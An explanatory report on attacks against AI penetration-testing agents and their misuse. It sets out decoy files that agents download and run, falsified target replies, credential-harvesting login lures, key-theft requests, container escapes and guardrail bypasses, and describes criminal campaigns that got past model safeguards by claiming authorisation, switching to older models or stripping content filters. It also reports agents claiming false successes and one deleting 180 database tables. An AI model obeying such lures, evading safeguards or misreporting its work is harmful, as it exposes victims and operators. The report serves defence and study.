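### A larger test without planted instructions

*Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini et al.) examined how far an attacker could get by controlling only the target. The researchers gave the 12 systems fairly favourable conditions. They turned on every optional sandbox and guardrail, changed default passwords, and assumed that the operator wipes the worker after each test, although few of the systems do this or recommend it.

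The decoy servers used deception instead of planted instructions telling the model what to do. Each server offered a file that the agent appeared to need for its work. The agent had to decide for itself to download the file and then to run it. Its instructions included a warning that the environment was untrusted, and it typically inspected the file before running it.

The large test covered every combination of ten of the systems, six models and three decoys, with one run each. The attacker's code executed in 176 of the 180 runs (97.8%).

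| Model | Runs in which the attacker's code ran |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 of 30 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30 of 30 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27 of 30 |

Pasquini and colleagues attribute all four failures to models that refused to begin a penetration test, so the failures are not evidence of resistance to the attack. Whenever an agent accepted the job, it found, inspected and ran the file.

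For the large test, the researchers copied the products' instructions and main tools into a common framework instead of running the ten products as shipped, and left out Artemis and nebula because they could not reproduce them faithfully. The result is therefore better evidence about the models and their instructions than about any finished product, although the researchers also verified attacks by hand from end to end. Their company, Cracken, sells an AI security-testing platform, so it gains if buyers distrust free alternatives. The paper does list the exact version of each system, so others can check its findings.

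The three decoys also share one basic idea. It worked very reliably against models from the first half of 2026 (176 out of 180, or 97.8%), but that rate may not hold for other deceptions.

### From the worker to the operator's machine

An attacker who can run code on the worker has only a foothold. What they can do next depends on how the developer built the rest of the system, which Pasquini and colleagues studied in the 12 systems themselves.

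| What the attacker gains | Design flaw | Result at the example firm | Systems affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the worker | The agent runs files that the target supplies | An attack on a stranger comes from the firm's address | 12 of 12 |
| Secrets | Keys or records are within the worker's reach | A thief reads other clients' findings or spends the firm's model budget | 11 of 12 |
| Lasting control | The worker can change code or settings that survive a reset | An intruder who got in during a test in March is still there in June | 10 of 12 |
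| Access to the operator's machine | There is no container, or the container has too many privileges | The attacker can reach the orchestrator, the exploit model and all stored reports | 10 of 12 |

The attacker usually moves next from the worker to the orchestrator. The researchers found two common routes. In some systems, the two shared a folder for reports and other files, and the worker could change files there that the orchestrator later ran as code or trusted as settings. In others, they shared a network, and the orchestrator accepted commands over it without requiring a password. Running the worker in its own container does little to block either route.

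Many systems keep the worker and the orchestrator in the same container, so an attacker who compromises the worker can read the keys to the operator's model accounts. RedAmon used separate containers, but both held the same internal key, which gave access to every user's stored conversations, including target addresses and any passwords typed into the chat. Pasquini and colleagues found all of this exposure unnecessary, because the worker doesn't need these secrets to do its job.

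To keep access after the operator wipes the worker, an attacker must change something that the wipe doesn't erase. In ten systems, the researchers could alter program code or configuration, which restores the attacker's access every time the system starts. In Artemis, they found only a way to plant text in the memory or saved skills that a model reads in later tests. This method is weaker because the model may not act on the text.

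In the last step, the attack reaches the operator's machine. METATRON, nebula and xalgorix have no container, so code that the agent runs is already running there. The other systems use containers, but their developers weaken them by granting extra privileges, because some scanners have to build unusual network packets, which an ordinary container forbids. Several developers granted far more privileges than the tools needed, and each extra one makes it easier to escape the container.

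The paper reports escapes that gave full control of the operator's machine in eight systems, but its summary table marks nine. The extra one seems to be PentestGPT, which is missing from its detailed list of escapes. In RedAmon, the attacker reached only the machine's network.

STRIX is the most useful comparison. As with the other 11 systems, the attacker could run code on its worker and send traffic anywhere. But the researchers found no reliable way to steal its secrets, keep access after a reset or reach the operator's machine. Agents in the large test fell for the same decoys regardless of their design, so this difference comes from how STRIX separates its parts rather than from a more careful model.

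### Why checking the model's requests failed

Seven of the 12 systems have guardrails to limit what the agent does, and the researchers bypassed all of them. Some guardrails allow or forbid particular commands, some check the target's address against the scope, and CAI's look for prompt injection.

The guardrails all checked the model's requests in the orchestrator, before the worker carried them out, but none checked what the worker then did. RedAmon, for example, has a list of about 150 sensitive domains, such as those of governments and banks, and uses a second model to review each tool call. Once an attacker's code runs on the worker, it can contact any of those domains directly, without a model request for the guardrails to check.

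The example firm could make the same mistake. Its orchestrator might check the address in every tool call against the client's list and reject any call to an address not on it. If the agent then runs a file from the portal, the orchestrator records a permitted action on a permitted target, even though the file connects to someone else's server. The control panel would show nothing unusual. Pasquini and colleagues found that an operator could reliably discover such misuse only by reading the worker's raw system logs, which nobody does routinely.

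A request can also hide its effect even when nobody has taken over the worker. For example, a request to run a script by name reveals little about what the script contains. Better filters can examine more of the text, but they must still predict what a program will do from a description of it.

Some of the developers had expected attackers. CAI's developers added its guardrails because of the injection study, and xalgorix decodes disguised commands before checking them. These defences failed because of where they were placed, so Pasquini and colleagues want to enforce limits outside the worker. Checking requests is still useful for catching accidental errors by the model, such as a mistyped address, because the request then accurately describes what will happen.

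### False evidence about a real weakness

Whoever controls a hostile target can defeat a test just by falsifying the replies that the agent relies on, without running anything on the tester's machines. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents cope with false replies.

The researchers used Juice Shop, a practice web shop with deliberate weaknesses, and placed a program between the shop and the agent. The program passed on every request unchanged but altered certain replies. The weakness always remained in the shop, and the agent always had at least one way to discover the truth. The researchers paired each run that had false replies with one that had genuine replies, using the same model, tools and budget. Five models produced 225 pairs, or 450 runs.

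A run counted as a success only if the agent obtained real evidence of the weakness, reported it, and had a record that supported the claim.

| What the false reply concealed | How often it appeared | Success with genuine replies | Success with false replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack on the shop's database had worked | Every time | 44.0% | 0% |
| The agent could see another customer's basket | Twice | 45.3% | 40.0% |
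| A login token exposed password data | Once | 84.0% | 58.7% |

In the database case, all five models fell to zero. The three cases differed in both how often the false reply appeared and what it concealed, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The database case is the most realistic of the three because a real attacker would have little reason to stop after one or two false replies.

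Agents kept trying when their database attacks seemed to fail. They took a median of 14 more actions than in the matching genuine run, and nine more of their actions were repeats. In 19 of the 75 runs they tried a different kind of attack, another part of the site or an independent check, but none of these attempts produced proof. In 18 further pairs of runs with twice the time, the agents did no better. A reviewer at the example firm could easily mistake such a long log for a thorough test.

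The study covers one application, and most runs were limited to 40 tool calls and 40 minutes. Higher limits might change the result. Comparisons between models are also uncertain because each model had only 15 pairs per case, so one run changes a model's score by nearly seven points. In the token case, GPT-5.5 lost 53.3 points, while GLM-5.2 gained 6.7, the equivalent of one run.

Other kinds of agent have the same weakness. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that false data containing no instructions misled leading coding and web agents. The paper attributes this to the agents' failure to separate trusted data from untrusted data.

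For the example firm, the likely attacker is an intruder who already uses a weakness in the client's portal and wants it left unfixed. If the intruder deceived the agent, it would report the portal as safe, and the client would have paid for false assurance. Isolating the worker, even perfectly, would not prevent this. The firm could check a sample of negative results against evidence that doesn't pass through the portal, such as its source code or a database log on another server. Without such evidence, the firm's report should say that the agent could not confirm a weakness, not that none exists.

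### Fake services that collect passwords

An attacker can also lure the agent away from the target. Markus Vervier, head of the company Persistent Security, demonstrated this on 25 June 2026 at TROOPERS, a security conference in Germany. According to TROOPERS's summary of the talk, *Counteroffensive AI*, the attacker leaves a clue, such as a support ticket that mentions another login service, where an agent will look for information. The agent may then try its test passwords on that service, which belongs to the attacker and records them.

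This attacker only needs to be able to post a message on the target, so it is weaker than the one in Pasquini and colleagues' study. Vervier (2026) argues in *Pwning AI Pentesters* that the method isn't prompt injection, because the clue gives the model false information about where to log in, not orders. A planted clue stays in place, so it can mislead every agent that tests the site in the following months.

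Single sign-on makes the problem worse. A website that uses it sends users to a separate service, often run by another company, to prove who they are. To log in to such a site, an agent has to follow links to outside domains and enter a password there. Vervier concludes that "the feature is the vulnerability". In his view, a list of approved login services fails when companies run their own or have undocumented ones, and asking a person to confirm each login defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent.

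That conclusion is too pessimistic for a contracted test. The client knows which login services it uses, and the example firm can ask for them before the test begins. If the orchestrator stores each password with its permitted destination, which the firm already needs to prevent mix-ups, it can refuse to send that password anywhere else. If the client forgets to mention a service, the agent will have to leave part of the portal untested until someone is available to confirm it, which is a small loss. The objection is much stronger for agents that run continuously with nobody available to ask.

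The talk gave a demonstration but no measured success rates, so it doesn't show how often agents fall for such clues. *CredLeakBench* (2026) can measure this for general-purpose agents. It gives an agent stored account details and tests whether the agent distinguishes the service a web page claims to be from the service entitled to the password.

TROOPERS recommends that companies commissioning a test create accounts solely for it, change the passwords as soon as it ends, and search user-written content for planted references. The accounts matter most, because an attacker who steals a password on the first day of a week-long test can use it for six more days unless the company changes it sooner. Each account should therefore have access only to what the test needs.

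### What a second group found

In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) describe a related experiment they ran in October. They used a decoy to try to persuade agents to hand over the keys to their own model accounts. They tested eight agents with two models each and ran every combination three times, for a total of 48 runs. The decoy obtained a key in nine of them (18.8%).

All nine came from CAI and PentestAgent. CAI disclosed its key in five of six runs, even though its instructions tell the model to look for malicious content in a target's replies. That kind of warning still wasn't enough to prevent disclosure more than a year after the 2025 study.

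The agents that kept their keys were protected in one of two ways. AIDA, Claude Code and PentestGPT ran on Claude models, which recognised the request as an attempt to steal a credential and refused. Strix ran its tools in a sandbox without access to the key, so the key would have been safe even if the model had been fooled. This agrees with the findings of Pasquini and colleagues on Strix, which neither group developed. With only three runs per combination, the exact percentages mean little, but both forms of protection are clear from the agents' records.

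### Should an operator trust the model or assume compromise?

People who favour better models as a defence against prompt injection can cite rapid progress. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. In a general injection test by Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded in 5.5% of cases against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. In 129 scenarios for browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports an average attack success rate of 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol when the hostile text arrived through a web page, file or tool.

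Agents also recognize honeypots better when they know what to look for. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) gave one group of agents a description of the signs that identify common honeypots. Those agents correctly identified 97% of honeypots and wrongly suspected the real service only 0.7% of the time. Agents without the description identified 19% of honeypots. Both groups had seen nearly the same evidence, so the description changed how the models interpreted it. However, the honeypots were well-known open-source products, and a description of known honeypots is of limited help against a new one.

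How safe Opus 4.8 appears depends on the type of attack. It resisted nearly all attacks in Gray Swan's test and refused every request for a key in *AgentTrap*, but it ran the attacker's code in all 30 trials of Pasquini and colleagues' test. Resisting injection tests mostly shows that a model recognises hostile instructions, and the decoy files in Pasquini and colleagues' test contained none.

Such tests may also restrict the attacker too much. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition with 41 scenarios, in which attackers controlled a fixed part of one email, file or web page. They knew more about the agent's task than someone controlling a target usually would, but a hostile target can shape every page the agent sees and keep trying for a week. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, at least one of 50 attempts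 would succeed about 85% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but older results also show that repeated attempts can greatly increase the chance of success. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time in one graphical setting without safeguards, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

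*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that training will ever make models immune to prompt injection. Whether an action is proper depends on its context, and an attacker can always construct a context in which a forbidden action looks legitimate. Tightening the rules to prevent this will also block some legitimate actions. Penetration testing seems especially exposed to this problem, since the job sometimes requires running a strange program from somebody else's server. The argument doesn't establish how often attacks will succeed, though, and a model that fails once in 10,000 hostile tests would be far safer in practice than one that fails every time.

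Anyone who assumes compromise, as Pasquini and colleagues do and PortSwigger recommends, doesn't need to settle that question. The evidence for this approach is good where the harm is a takeover. In two independent studies, separation protected STRIX's secrets even though the models could be fooled. Separation also protects against tricks nobody has thought of yet, because it doesn't depend on recognising them.

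Designing a system on the assumption that its agent will be compromised does not ensure that the agent's findings are true. Isolating the worker from everything else would not have prevented any of the failed database tests in *ATOBench*. Isolation also can't fully protect a password that the agent has to use on the target, so the model's judgement still matters.

The example firm should therefore design its system assuming that some target will take over the worker, and choose its models partly by how well they detect false evidence. It can test this by making some of its trial servers return false replies. Injection scores from model providers can't replace this test, because a model can ignore every planted instruction and still accept a false message on a login page that the attack has failed.

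## Use by people without permission to attack

Strix kept its operators' secrets safe in two studies because its parts are well separated. This separation protects whoever runs an agent, including a criminal, but not the people they attack. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes a criminal who ran Strix against 138 computers in nine days of August 2026, looking for ways into online shops.

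Testers and criminals both need the software to find a weakness, prove that the weakness is real and carry on after failures, so a developer who improves it for one improves it for the other. The main difference is whether the target's owner has given permission, which the traffic doesn't show. Some actions point to crime, such as planting code on a shop's payment page to copy card numbers, but they usually come after the break-in.

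### Four routes to misuse

The routes differ in who runs the servers during the attack, and therefore in who can stop it.

| Route | Example | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A legitimate customer exceeds scope | A client adds a competitor's address to the list for its own test | The firm, by checking who owns each address |
| A thief uses a stolen account | Someone logs in as a member of staff and starts a test at night | The firm, by checking logins and having a second person approve targets |
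| A stranger takes over an exposed panel | The control panel is open to the internet and accepts a new goal without a password | The firm, by closing the panel |
| Someone copies public code | A criminal downloads an open-source agent and runs it on a rented server | The developer, before publication; afterwards, mainly the companies that supply models and servers |

While the example firm runs the servers, it can switch them off and read its own logs. If someone copies the code and runs it elsewhere, the developer can't cut off their access by closing an account and has no logs of what they do.

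A customer who exceeds the authorised scope may be acting in good faith. For example, a company might order a test of a supplier's system because it believes the supply contract allows one. The supplier suffers the same intrusion whatever the customer's motives, so the testing firm should ask for the system owner's agreement rather than try to judge those motives.

The best-documented recent campaigns all involve copied code, but the other routes are not necessarily rare. Researchers can find a criminal's server by searching the internet, while a testing firm has little reason to disclose that a customer used its service to attack a competitor.

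### GTG-1002

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. Grey Dynamics' *AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage*, a newsletter for intelligence professionals, puts the AI's share of the tactical work at 80–90%. Anthropic said that people chose the targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each attack, and that only a small number of the attacks succeeded. The attackers bypassed Claude's safeguards by disguising the purpose of their requests.

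The 80–90% figure measures the AI's share of the work, not the importance of that work. A person may need only a minute to approve the step from scanning to exploitation, while the scan takes the agent hours, so a human can keep close control even when the AI does most of the work.

Claude also sometimes made errors that a testing firm would recognise, such as reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent about ten days investigating it, closing accounts and notifying the organisations affected. It could detect and investigate the activity because the requests passed through its own service.

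### The largest Cairn campaign

Since September 2026, four security companies have described attacks that used Cairn, an open-source program that coordinates AI agents. A user enters a starting point and a goal. The agents post each fact they discover to a shared board, decide what to try next, and continue until they reach the goal or run out of options. The user can add hints to the board but doesn't have to.

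Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, discovered the largest of these campaigns by searching for Cairn control panels that anyone could view without logging in. In *Inside Cairn* (2026), he reports finding more than 20 that were probably malicious. Fourteen of them appeared to belong to one Chinese-speaking person or group, which NorForge calls AIA0001.

This attacker wanted lasting access to online shops and their payment systems, to make money from it later. A largely automatic process supplied the targets, which were busy shops in the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia where a program had confirmed that customers could place orders. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), which carries the full Reuters story, reports that the instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. Between 25 September and mid-October,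 the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and got into those of more than 100 companies, typically after about 23 hours. Antipov's *ИИ-агенты атаковали 1200 сайтов в четырёх странах и взломали более 100 компаний* (2026) reports that some tasks ran for more than five days.

In one case, the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application. They then searched old records for related systems and found a separate control panel. After hours of attempts, they reported that they could run commands on its server. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, told Reuters that such solutions are not easy to devise.

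NorForge did not name the victims, but Reuters identified them from the panels. *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (Reuters, 2026) lists the farm-equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins. Their replies suggest that a company can be called "breached" when the attacker reached only a minor website. SharkNinja said the attacker had reached a standalone site with product support information, and Cummins was investigating a site run by an outside supplier. Deere said it had seen no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information. Reuters could not establish how much data the attacker took.

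If failed attempts lasted as long as successful ones, at 23 hours each, the 1,200 attempts would total 27,600 hours over about three weeks. The attacker would have had about 55 attempts running at any moment, or four on each panel. One person working eight hours a day could have completed about seven such attempts in that time.

### What a $50 breach leaves out

Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of model access. With the rounded totals, the arithmetic is simple:

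| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| $5,000 ÷ 1,200 targets | About $4 per attempt |
| $5,000 ÷ 100 breaches | $50 per breach |
| 100 breaches ÷ 1,200 targets | About 8% success |

The information about the targets and most of the breaches comes from the attacker's own records, in which the agents reported their results. NorForge confirmed some breaches independently. On a large parts supplier's site, for example, it found a working back door that let an outsider upload files. The $5,000 is an estimate, because NorForge had no bills. It depends partly on which model did the work. From the names of the attacker's processes, the researchers inferred that it was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap Chinese model, used together with Claude Code.

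False claims of success would affect these estimates more than small changes in the inputs. Using Snorre's count of just over 1,100 projects instead of Reuters' count of more than 1,200 sites raises the cost of an attempt only to about $4.50. If half of the reported breaches were false, each real one would have cost $100 and the success rate would be about 4%.

The estimate also omits the servers, the work of building the target list, any earlier failed trials, the cost of turning access into money, and the attacker's time. Each attack needed little of that time, but somebody had to set up 14 panels and the process that fed them.

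The $50 figure is useful for estimating the risk to shops in general, but not the risk to a particular shop. This attacker broke into whichever shops happened to be weak and gave up on the other 92%, so an attacker can't expect to spend $50 and get into a company of their choice. A well-maintained shop that resists the first attempt will probably resist the next 11 for the same reasons. The chance of getting in within 12 attempts is therefore probably lower for such a shop than the roughly 63% it would be if every attempt had an independent 8% chance.

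### Three other Cairn campaigns

The other campaigns had different targets and purposes. Their totals measure different things, so adding them together or using them to rank the attackers by success rate would be misleading.

| Campaign | Period in 2026 | Attempts or targets | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft from online retailers | From July; best records for 10–15 September | 105 projects in those six days | At least 27 companies compromised |
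| Espionage | August and September | 25 operations against at least 19 organisations | Access or data at 10 organisations |
| Attacks on East Asian universities | From 8 September | Two universities described in detail | A foothold at one, and access to the other's network |

Sela, of Gambit Security, reconstructed the retail campaign from a server the criminal used. Strix looked for weaknesses, Cairn exploited them, and a general-purpose agent called Hermes coordinated the work. The criminal took at least 600,000 unexpired card records from two companies and put card-stealing code on five companies' websites. Gambit verified much of this from the stolen data and from code still on victims' sites, but relied on the agents' logs for the rest. Gambit reports at least 27 breached companies, while Reuters reports 25.

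The $25 in Gambit's title is the average cost of a scan, not of a breach. In the criminal's own cost review, 101 completed scans cost an average of $25.46 each, with a range from $3.13 to $79.31. Each compromise cost more. The criminal's account showed $7,006 of spending over the four weeks to 25 August, or about $250 a day, and the volume of model calls then roughly doubled. If the daily cost was between $250 and $500, the six best-recorded days cost $1,500 to $3,000, or $56 to $111 for each of the 27 companies. That is close to NorForge's estimate, which is based on different evidence.

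People played a larger part here than in the NorForge case. The criminal typed 1,951 prompts into Hermes over 260 sessions, mostly to launch attacks or decide what to do after getting in. Hermes ran on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model that was still for sale, because newer models had refused the requests.

This campaign also shows that an attacker's spending is a poor measure of the victim's loss. Antipov reports that at one company, an automatic routine for removing traces deleted 180 database tables, including backups. A testing firm's agent could do similar damage while cleaning up after an authorised test.

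Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the espionage campaign in *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026). Unit 42 has moderate confidence that the attackers were collecting intelligence for China. In *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*, Mirko Zorz (2026) reports that Cairn's log recorded access to more than a million members' records at an American teachers' union. He also reports that individual operations took from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours.

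The espionage group told the models that its clients had authorised every job, and neither of the two model families it used refused. A statement of permission in a prompt is therefore very weak evidence of permission. The group also did some work by hand. One task began with network details and shared passwords that someone had gathered in advance, and the group appears to have retried targets with a stronger model after a weaker one failed. This preparation and the repeat attempts may help to explain why the group got into about half of its targets, compared with 8% in the NorForge case.

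Amazon's security researchers found the university campaign on 10 September through another open panel. The attacker had supplied a list of addresses and a short goal. Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, reports that one series of 148 actions failed over 16 hours, and that the agents spent another six hours trying more than 30,000 username and password combinations without success.

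The agents then found a previously unreported flaw (a zero-day) in an open-source medical-imaging application. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that they went from examining the application to writing files on its server in about 11 minutes. The attacker intervened in one session to direct the agents into a second university's network. *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US government has since told its agencies to repair the flaw. The agents had failed for nearly a day before those 11 minutes, and their persistence is probably more important than their speed, because most human attackers would have moved to another target by then.

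### Testers who left their own panels open

NorForge found that apparently legitimate testing teams, as well as criminals, had left their panels open. Snorre reports "a considerable number" of such teams and says the mistake put their clients at risk. He did not name the teams or publish a count, so the share of testing firms with this problem is unknown. He also did not confirm that each team had permission for its tests.

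An open Cairn panel can show the targets, the weaknesses the agents have found, and the passwords and keys they have collected. According to Antipov, NorForge found hundreds of such secrets, and an automatic check confirmed that 11% of them still worked. The true share could be higher, because such a check may be unable to test some kinds of password. The panels also seemed to let visitors interfere with the agents, although the researchers did not try it. If visitors can, leaving a panel open exposes a client's data and also lets a stranger use a working attack system.

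At the example firm, an open panel could reveal the unrepaired weaknesses of about 49 clients at once. A criminal who found it wouldn't need to pay $4 for an attempt, because the firm would already have found the weaknesses. The firm should keep the panel on a private network, require a login there as well, and try every week to reach it from an outside connection. It should also remove finished tests from the panel once the client has the report, although staff will then be unable to look up old tests in the browser.

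The open panels also skew what researchers know about misuse. NorForge and Amazon could study their cases because an attacker had been careless, so the record leaves out more careful attackers. NorForge saw no obvious state-sponsored activity on the panels it found, and assumed that state-sponsored groups know how to secure theirs. A month later, Amazon described a China-linked attacker who had not secured their panel, but others may have secured theirs.

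### Estimating the misuse risk that a tool adds

Cairn played a role in more than 100 breaches, but some of them would have happened without it. Some of the attackers would have used another agent, an ordinary scanner or their own scripts, and other attackers would have breached some of the same shops. To estimate what a tool adds, a developer has to compare attackers who have it with attackers who have only the best available substitute.

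| What to compare | Evidence from the Cairn cases | What a developer still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $4 in model use per attempt | What the same attempt costs with other free agents |
| Skill | Fewer than 100 characters of instructions | Whether a beginner could also find targets and run the servers |
| Speed | About 23 hours for a typical success | How long a skilled person needs on the same sites |
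| Scale | Perhaps 55 attempts at once | How many attempts other tools can run at once |

The evidence is strongest for an increase in the scale of attacks. Unit 42 concluded that AI had raised the volume and coverage of the espionage attacks without making them more complex, since most relied on familiar weaknesses such as poor passwords and old, unpatched flaws. Fagerland was more impressed by the agents' technique, and the university case involved a new flaw. These findings are compatible, because agents that make thousands of ordinary attempts will occasionally succeed with an unusual one.

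The evidence that Cairn lets beginners attack is much weaker. The instructions were short, but the people who wrote them could automate the supply of targets, modify open-source software and decide what to do with a compromised server.

A developer can quantify the comparison. Suppose 20 criminal groups using existing tools each make 1,200 attempts a year with an 8% success rate, for a total of 1,920 breaches. A new agent would raise the success rate to 12% and be simple enough for ten more groups to start.

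30 × 1,200 × 12% = 4,320 breaches with the new agent

4,320 − 1,920 = 2,400 added breaches

The existing groups' better success rate accounts for 960 of the added breaches. The ten new groups would add another 960 even at the old rate, and 480 more because they also have the better tool. Making an agent easier to use can therefore add as much risk as making it better at breaking in. A developer who ignored the substitutes would attribute all 4,320 breaches to the new agent, which is 80% too many. If an equally good free agent appeared after six months, the new agent would add only about 1,200 breaches in its first year.

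All these inputs are invented, and a real developer would have to use wide ranges. The developer can measure some of them before release by giving two similar groups the same practice networks and budget. One group uses the new agent and the other uses the best free alternatives. The number of new attackers is harder to estimate, because no laboratory trial shows who will decide to become a criminal.

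When many developers each compare a new release with the tools already available, each can correctly conclude that one more release changes little. But the increases compound, so if ten releases in a row each raise the number of breaches by 10%, the total ends up about 2.6 times as high. Developers should therefore estimate the combined effect of the last few releases as well as the effect of their own.

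### The dispute over open release

One argument for publishing these agents is that they help defenders who couldn't otherwise afford a test. Many small companies can't pay for the hours that manual testing takes. By NorForge's estimate, the $5,000 spent on the attacks would have paid for testing all 1,200 shops for their owners. Most of the espionage group's methods also relied on weaknesses that owners can fix once they know about them.

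Public code also lets outsiders find faults in the agents themselves. Pasquini and colleagues could examine the design of 12 agents in detail because the agents are open source. A company that buys a closed product usually has to accept the vendor's description of how the product separates its credentials and workers.

Withholding one tool may achieve little when others are available. The retail criminal already had three tools and could probably have continued without Cairn, though perhaps more slowly. Making Cairn private now would not delete the copies that attackers already have, and the espionage group runs its own customised version.

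The argument against release also rests on the fact that nobody can recall published code. A company that runs an agent as a service can close a criminal's account, but a developer who has published the code can't cut off criminals' access or keep the code's restrictions in place. The retail criminal added a component to Hermes to remove its content filters, and the espionage group gave Cairn a set of attack methods that the public version lacks.

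Free access to the agent helps defenders only to the extent that somebody tests the shops and pays for the repairs. An owner who finds a weakness has to repair it, test the repair and keep the shop running in the meantime, while an attacker can use the weakness immediately. Many small shops will never run the agent, but an attacker can run it against all 1,200.

Delaying the public release of a new agent can prevent harm if the agent is much better than those people can already download and defenders use the time to test and repair their systems. The delay is less useful if open-source agents are likely to become as capable within weeks. If the new agent is only about as good as existing ones, keeping it private does little to hinder attackers and deprives small defenders of a tool.

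Default settings deserve more attention in this dispute. Cairn's author told users on X that the platform "was not designed for hacking attacks". But Mirko Zorz reports that Cairn's standard prompts include an instruction never to refuse a task. A developer can leave out such an instruction before publishing an agent, and can require a password to open the panel. A determined criminal will quickly undo both changes, but a careless testing team will probably leave the password in place.

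Developers should require a password for the panels, because open panels show victims' passwords and weaknesses to every other criminal who looks, and they expose the clients of honest testers as well. This has a real drawback, since a password would also have hidden the criminals from NorForge and Amazon. Researchers would lose a source of warnings, and some victims would find out later or not at all.

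## Limiting damage through isolation, network rules and approvals

A password on the control panel stops strangers from giving an agent a new goal, but it does not protect against bad decisions by the model or a target that takes over the worker. Pasquini and colleagues propose an architecture for those cases. They assume that an attacker will eventually run code on the worker. The operator therefore treats the worker as expendable and arranges the other parts so that an attacker who controls it gains very little.

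Suppose the example firm starts with its orchestrator, worker and exploit model on one computer, sharing a folder and a network. The firm would first give the worker its own container and network, keep all its long-lived secrets with the orchestrator, and move the exploit model to another machine. It would then add an egress filter outside the worker to restrict which destinations the worker's traffic can reach. The table shows the path of a tool call through the new layout.

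| Where the call goes | Control | Sign that the control has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Control panel | Login, private network, second person for new targets | A test appears that nobody on the staff started |
| Orchestrator | Comparison of each call with the client's scope | A trial call to a forbidden address reaches the worker |
| Reviewer | Approval of risky actions | Reviewers approve planted requests that they should reject |
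| Worker | No stored secrets, few privileges, a fresh copy for each test | Someone uses a decoy key that the firm left in the worker |
| Privileged worker | A narrow interface to one tool | It starts a program other than that tool |
| Egress filter | Blocking of every destination not on the list | A daily probe from the worker reaches an outside address |
| Back to the orchestrator | One inspected route for files, and labelled notes | A file reaches the operator's machine without a log entry |
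| Log | Records that the worker can't alter | The filter records a connection that matches no tool call |
| End of the test | Stopping, revocation and clean-up | A test password still works the next day |

A firm that buys a finished product may be unable to change how it is built, but it can ask the vendor about each row of the table. The 173 requirements in OWASP's *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* can serve as a longer list of questions. They include 26 on enforcing scope and 19 on human oversight, though the standard's version number, 0.1.0, marks it as an early draft.

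### The control panel and the client's permission

Even if the panel is on a private network and behind a login, the orchestrator should require a session secret with every request from the panel, so that a compromised worker can't impersonate the user. An attacker who steals a session cookie could still impersonate the user, but short sessions and a fresh login before any change of target reduce that risk. Requiring a second person to approve each new target reduces it further, and at five minutes per test, this would take the firm about 17 hours a year.

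If scope is only a text field, anyone with a login can edit it. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (dos Santos, 2026) proposes a signed grant instead, a small file that names the client, the operator, the permitted systems, the most serious action allowed and the dates. Software checks the signature before it allows an action. Events during the test can narrow the grant but never widen it, and the client can revoke it.

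NeuroSploit, the testing tool that dos Santos develops, signs grants of permission with a shared secret, so anyone who can check a grant can also forge one. Dos Santos recommends that the client instead sign with a private key that the operator never holds. The signature then proves who gave permission, although it can't prove that the client owns the systems.

NeuroSploit also shows how a scope check can fail unnoticed. It passed all 312 automated tests, including 27 on grants and scope. But when dos Santos ran the whole program with a main target outside the grant, it scanned that target and logged the start of the test as allowed. The example firm can check for the same fault by loading a grant for one of its own servers and entering a goal that names another. It should repeat the trial with an expired grant, an altered grant and an address written in an unusual form.

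### Turning a written scope into rules

A client's letter authorising a test usually leaves gaps that a human tester would fill with common sense or a phone call. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) works through a letter that permits tests of all subdomains of one site, allows only two types of web request, both meant for reading, and caps the total at 10,000 requests. The paper converts this letter into a contract. Before each action, a monitor checks whether the destination is in scope, the contract allows this type of action, any budget remains, and the data may go to this recipient.

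The proof shows that the actions the monitor allows always obey the contract, whatever the model tries to do. It assumes that the monitor detects every action and describes it correctly. It doesn't cover cases where the operator wrote the wrong contract, which is easy to do when working from a letter.

| Issue | What can go wrong | Rule the firm can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Shared hosting | The portal's address also serves other companies' sites | Allow only web requests that name the client's site; leave other services at that address alone unless the host agrees |
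| Changing addresses | The client gives up an address and a stranger receives it | Look up names outside the worker, keep each result for a few minutes, and stop traffic if it changes |
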